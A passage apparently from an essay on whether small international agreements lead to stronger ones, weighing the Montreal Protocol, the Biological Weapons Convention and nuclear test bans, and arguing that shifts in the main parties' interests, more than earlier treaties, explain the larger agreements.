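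If only ozone counts as a small agreement that grew into an effective large one, then one of the four cases succeeded. In a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 1% to 81%. But people chose these cases because they are famous, so the true rate is even more uncertain than that range suggests.

A small first agreement can lead to a much stronger one. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments reached a near-total ban on ozone-depleting chemicals about five years after an agreement on research. The Biological Weapons Convention, however, has gone half a century without inspections, even after its members learned that one of them had cheated on an enormous scale.

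The order of events also helps show what caused the larger agreements. DuPont resumed its search for substitutes before the Montreal Protocol, and Moscow and Washington stopped testing nuclear weapons before they signed the complete ban. In both cases the larger agreement followed a change in what the main parties wanted, and the earlier treaty can explain only part of that change. Where the main parties' interests stayed the same, as with inspections of biological laboratories, decades of further meetings achieved little.
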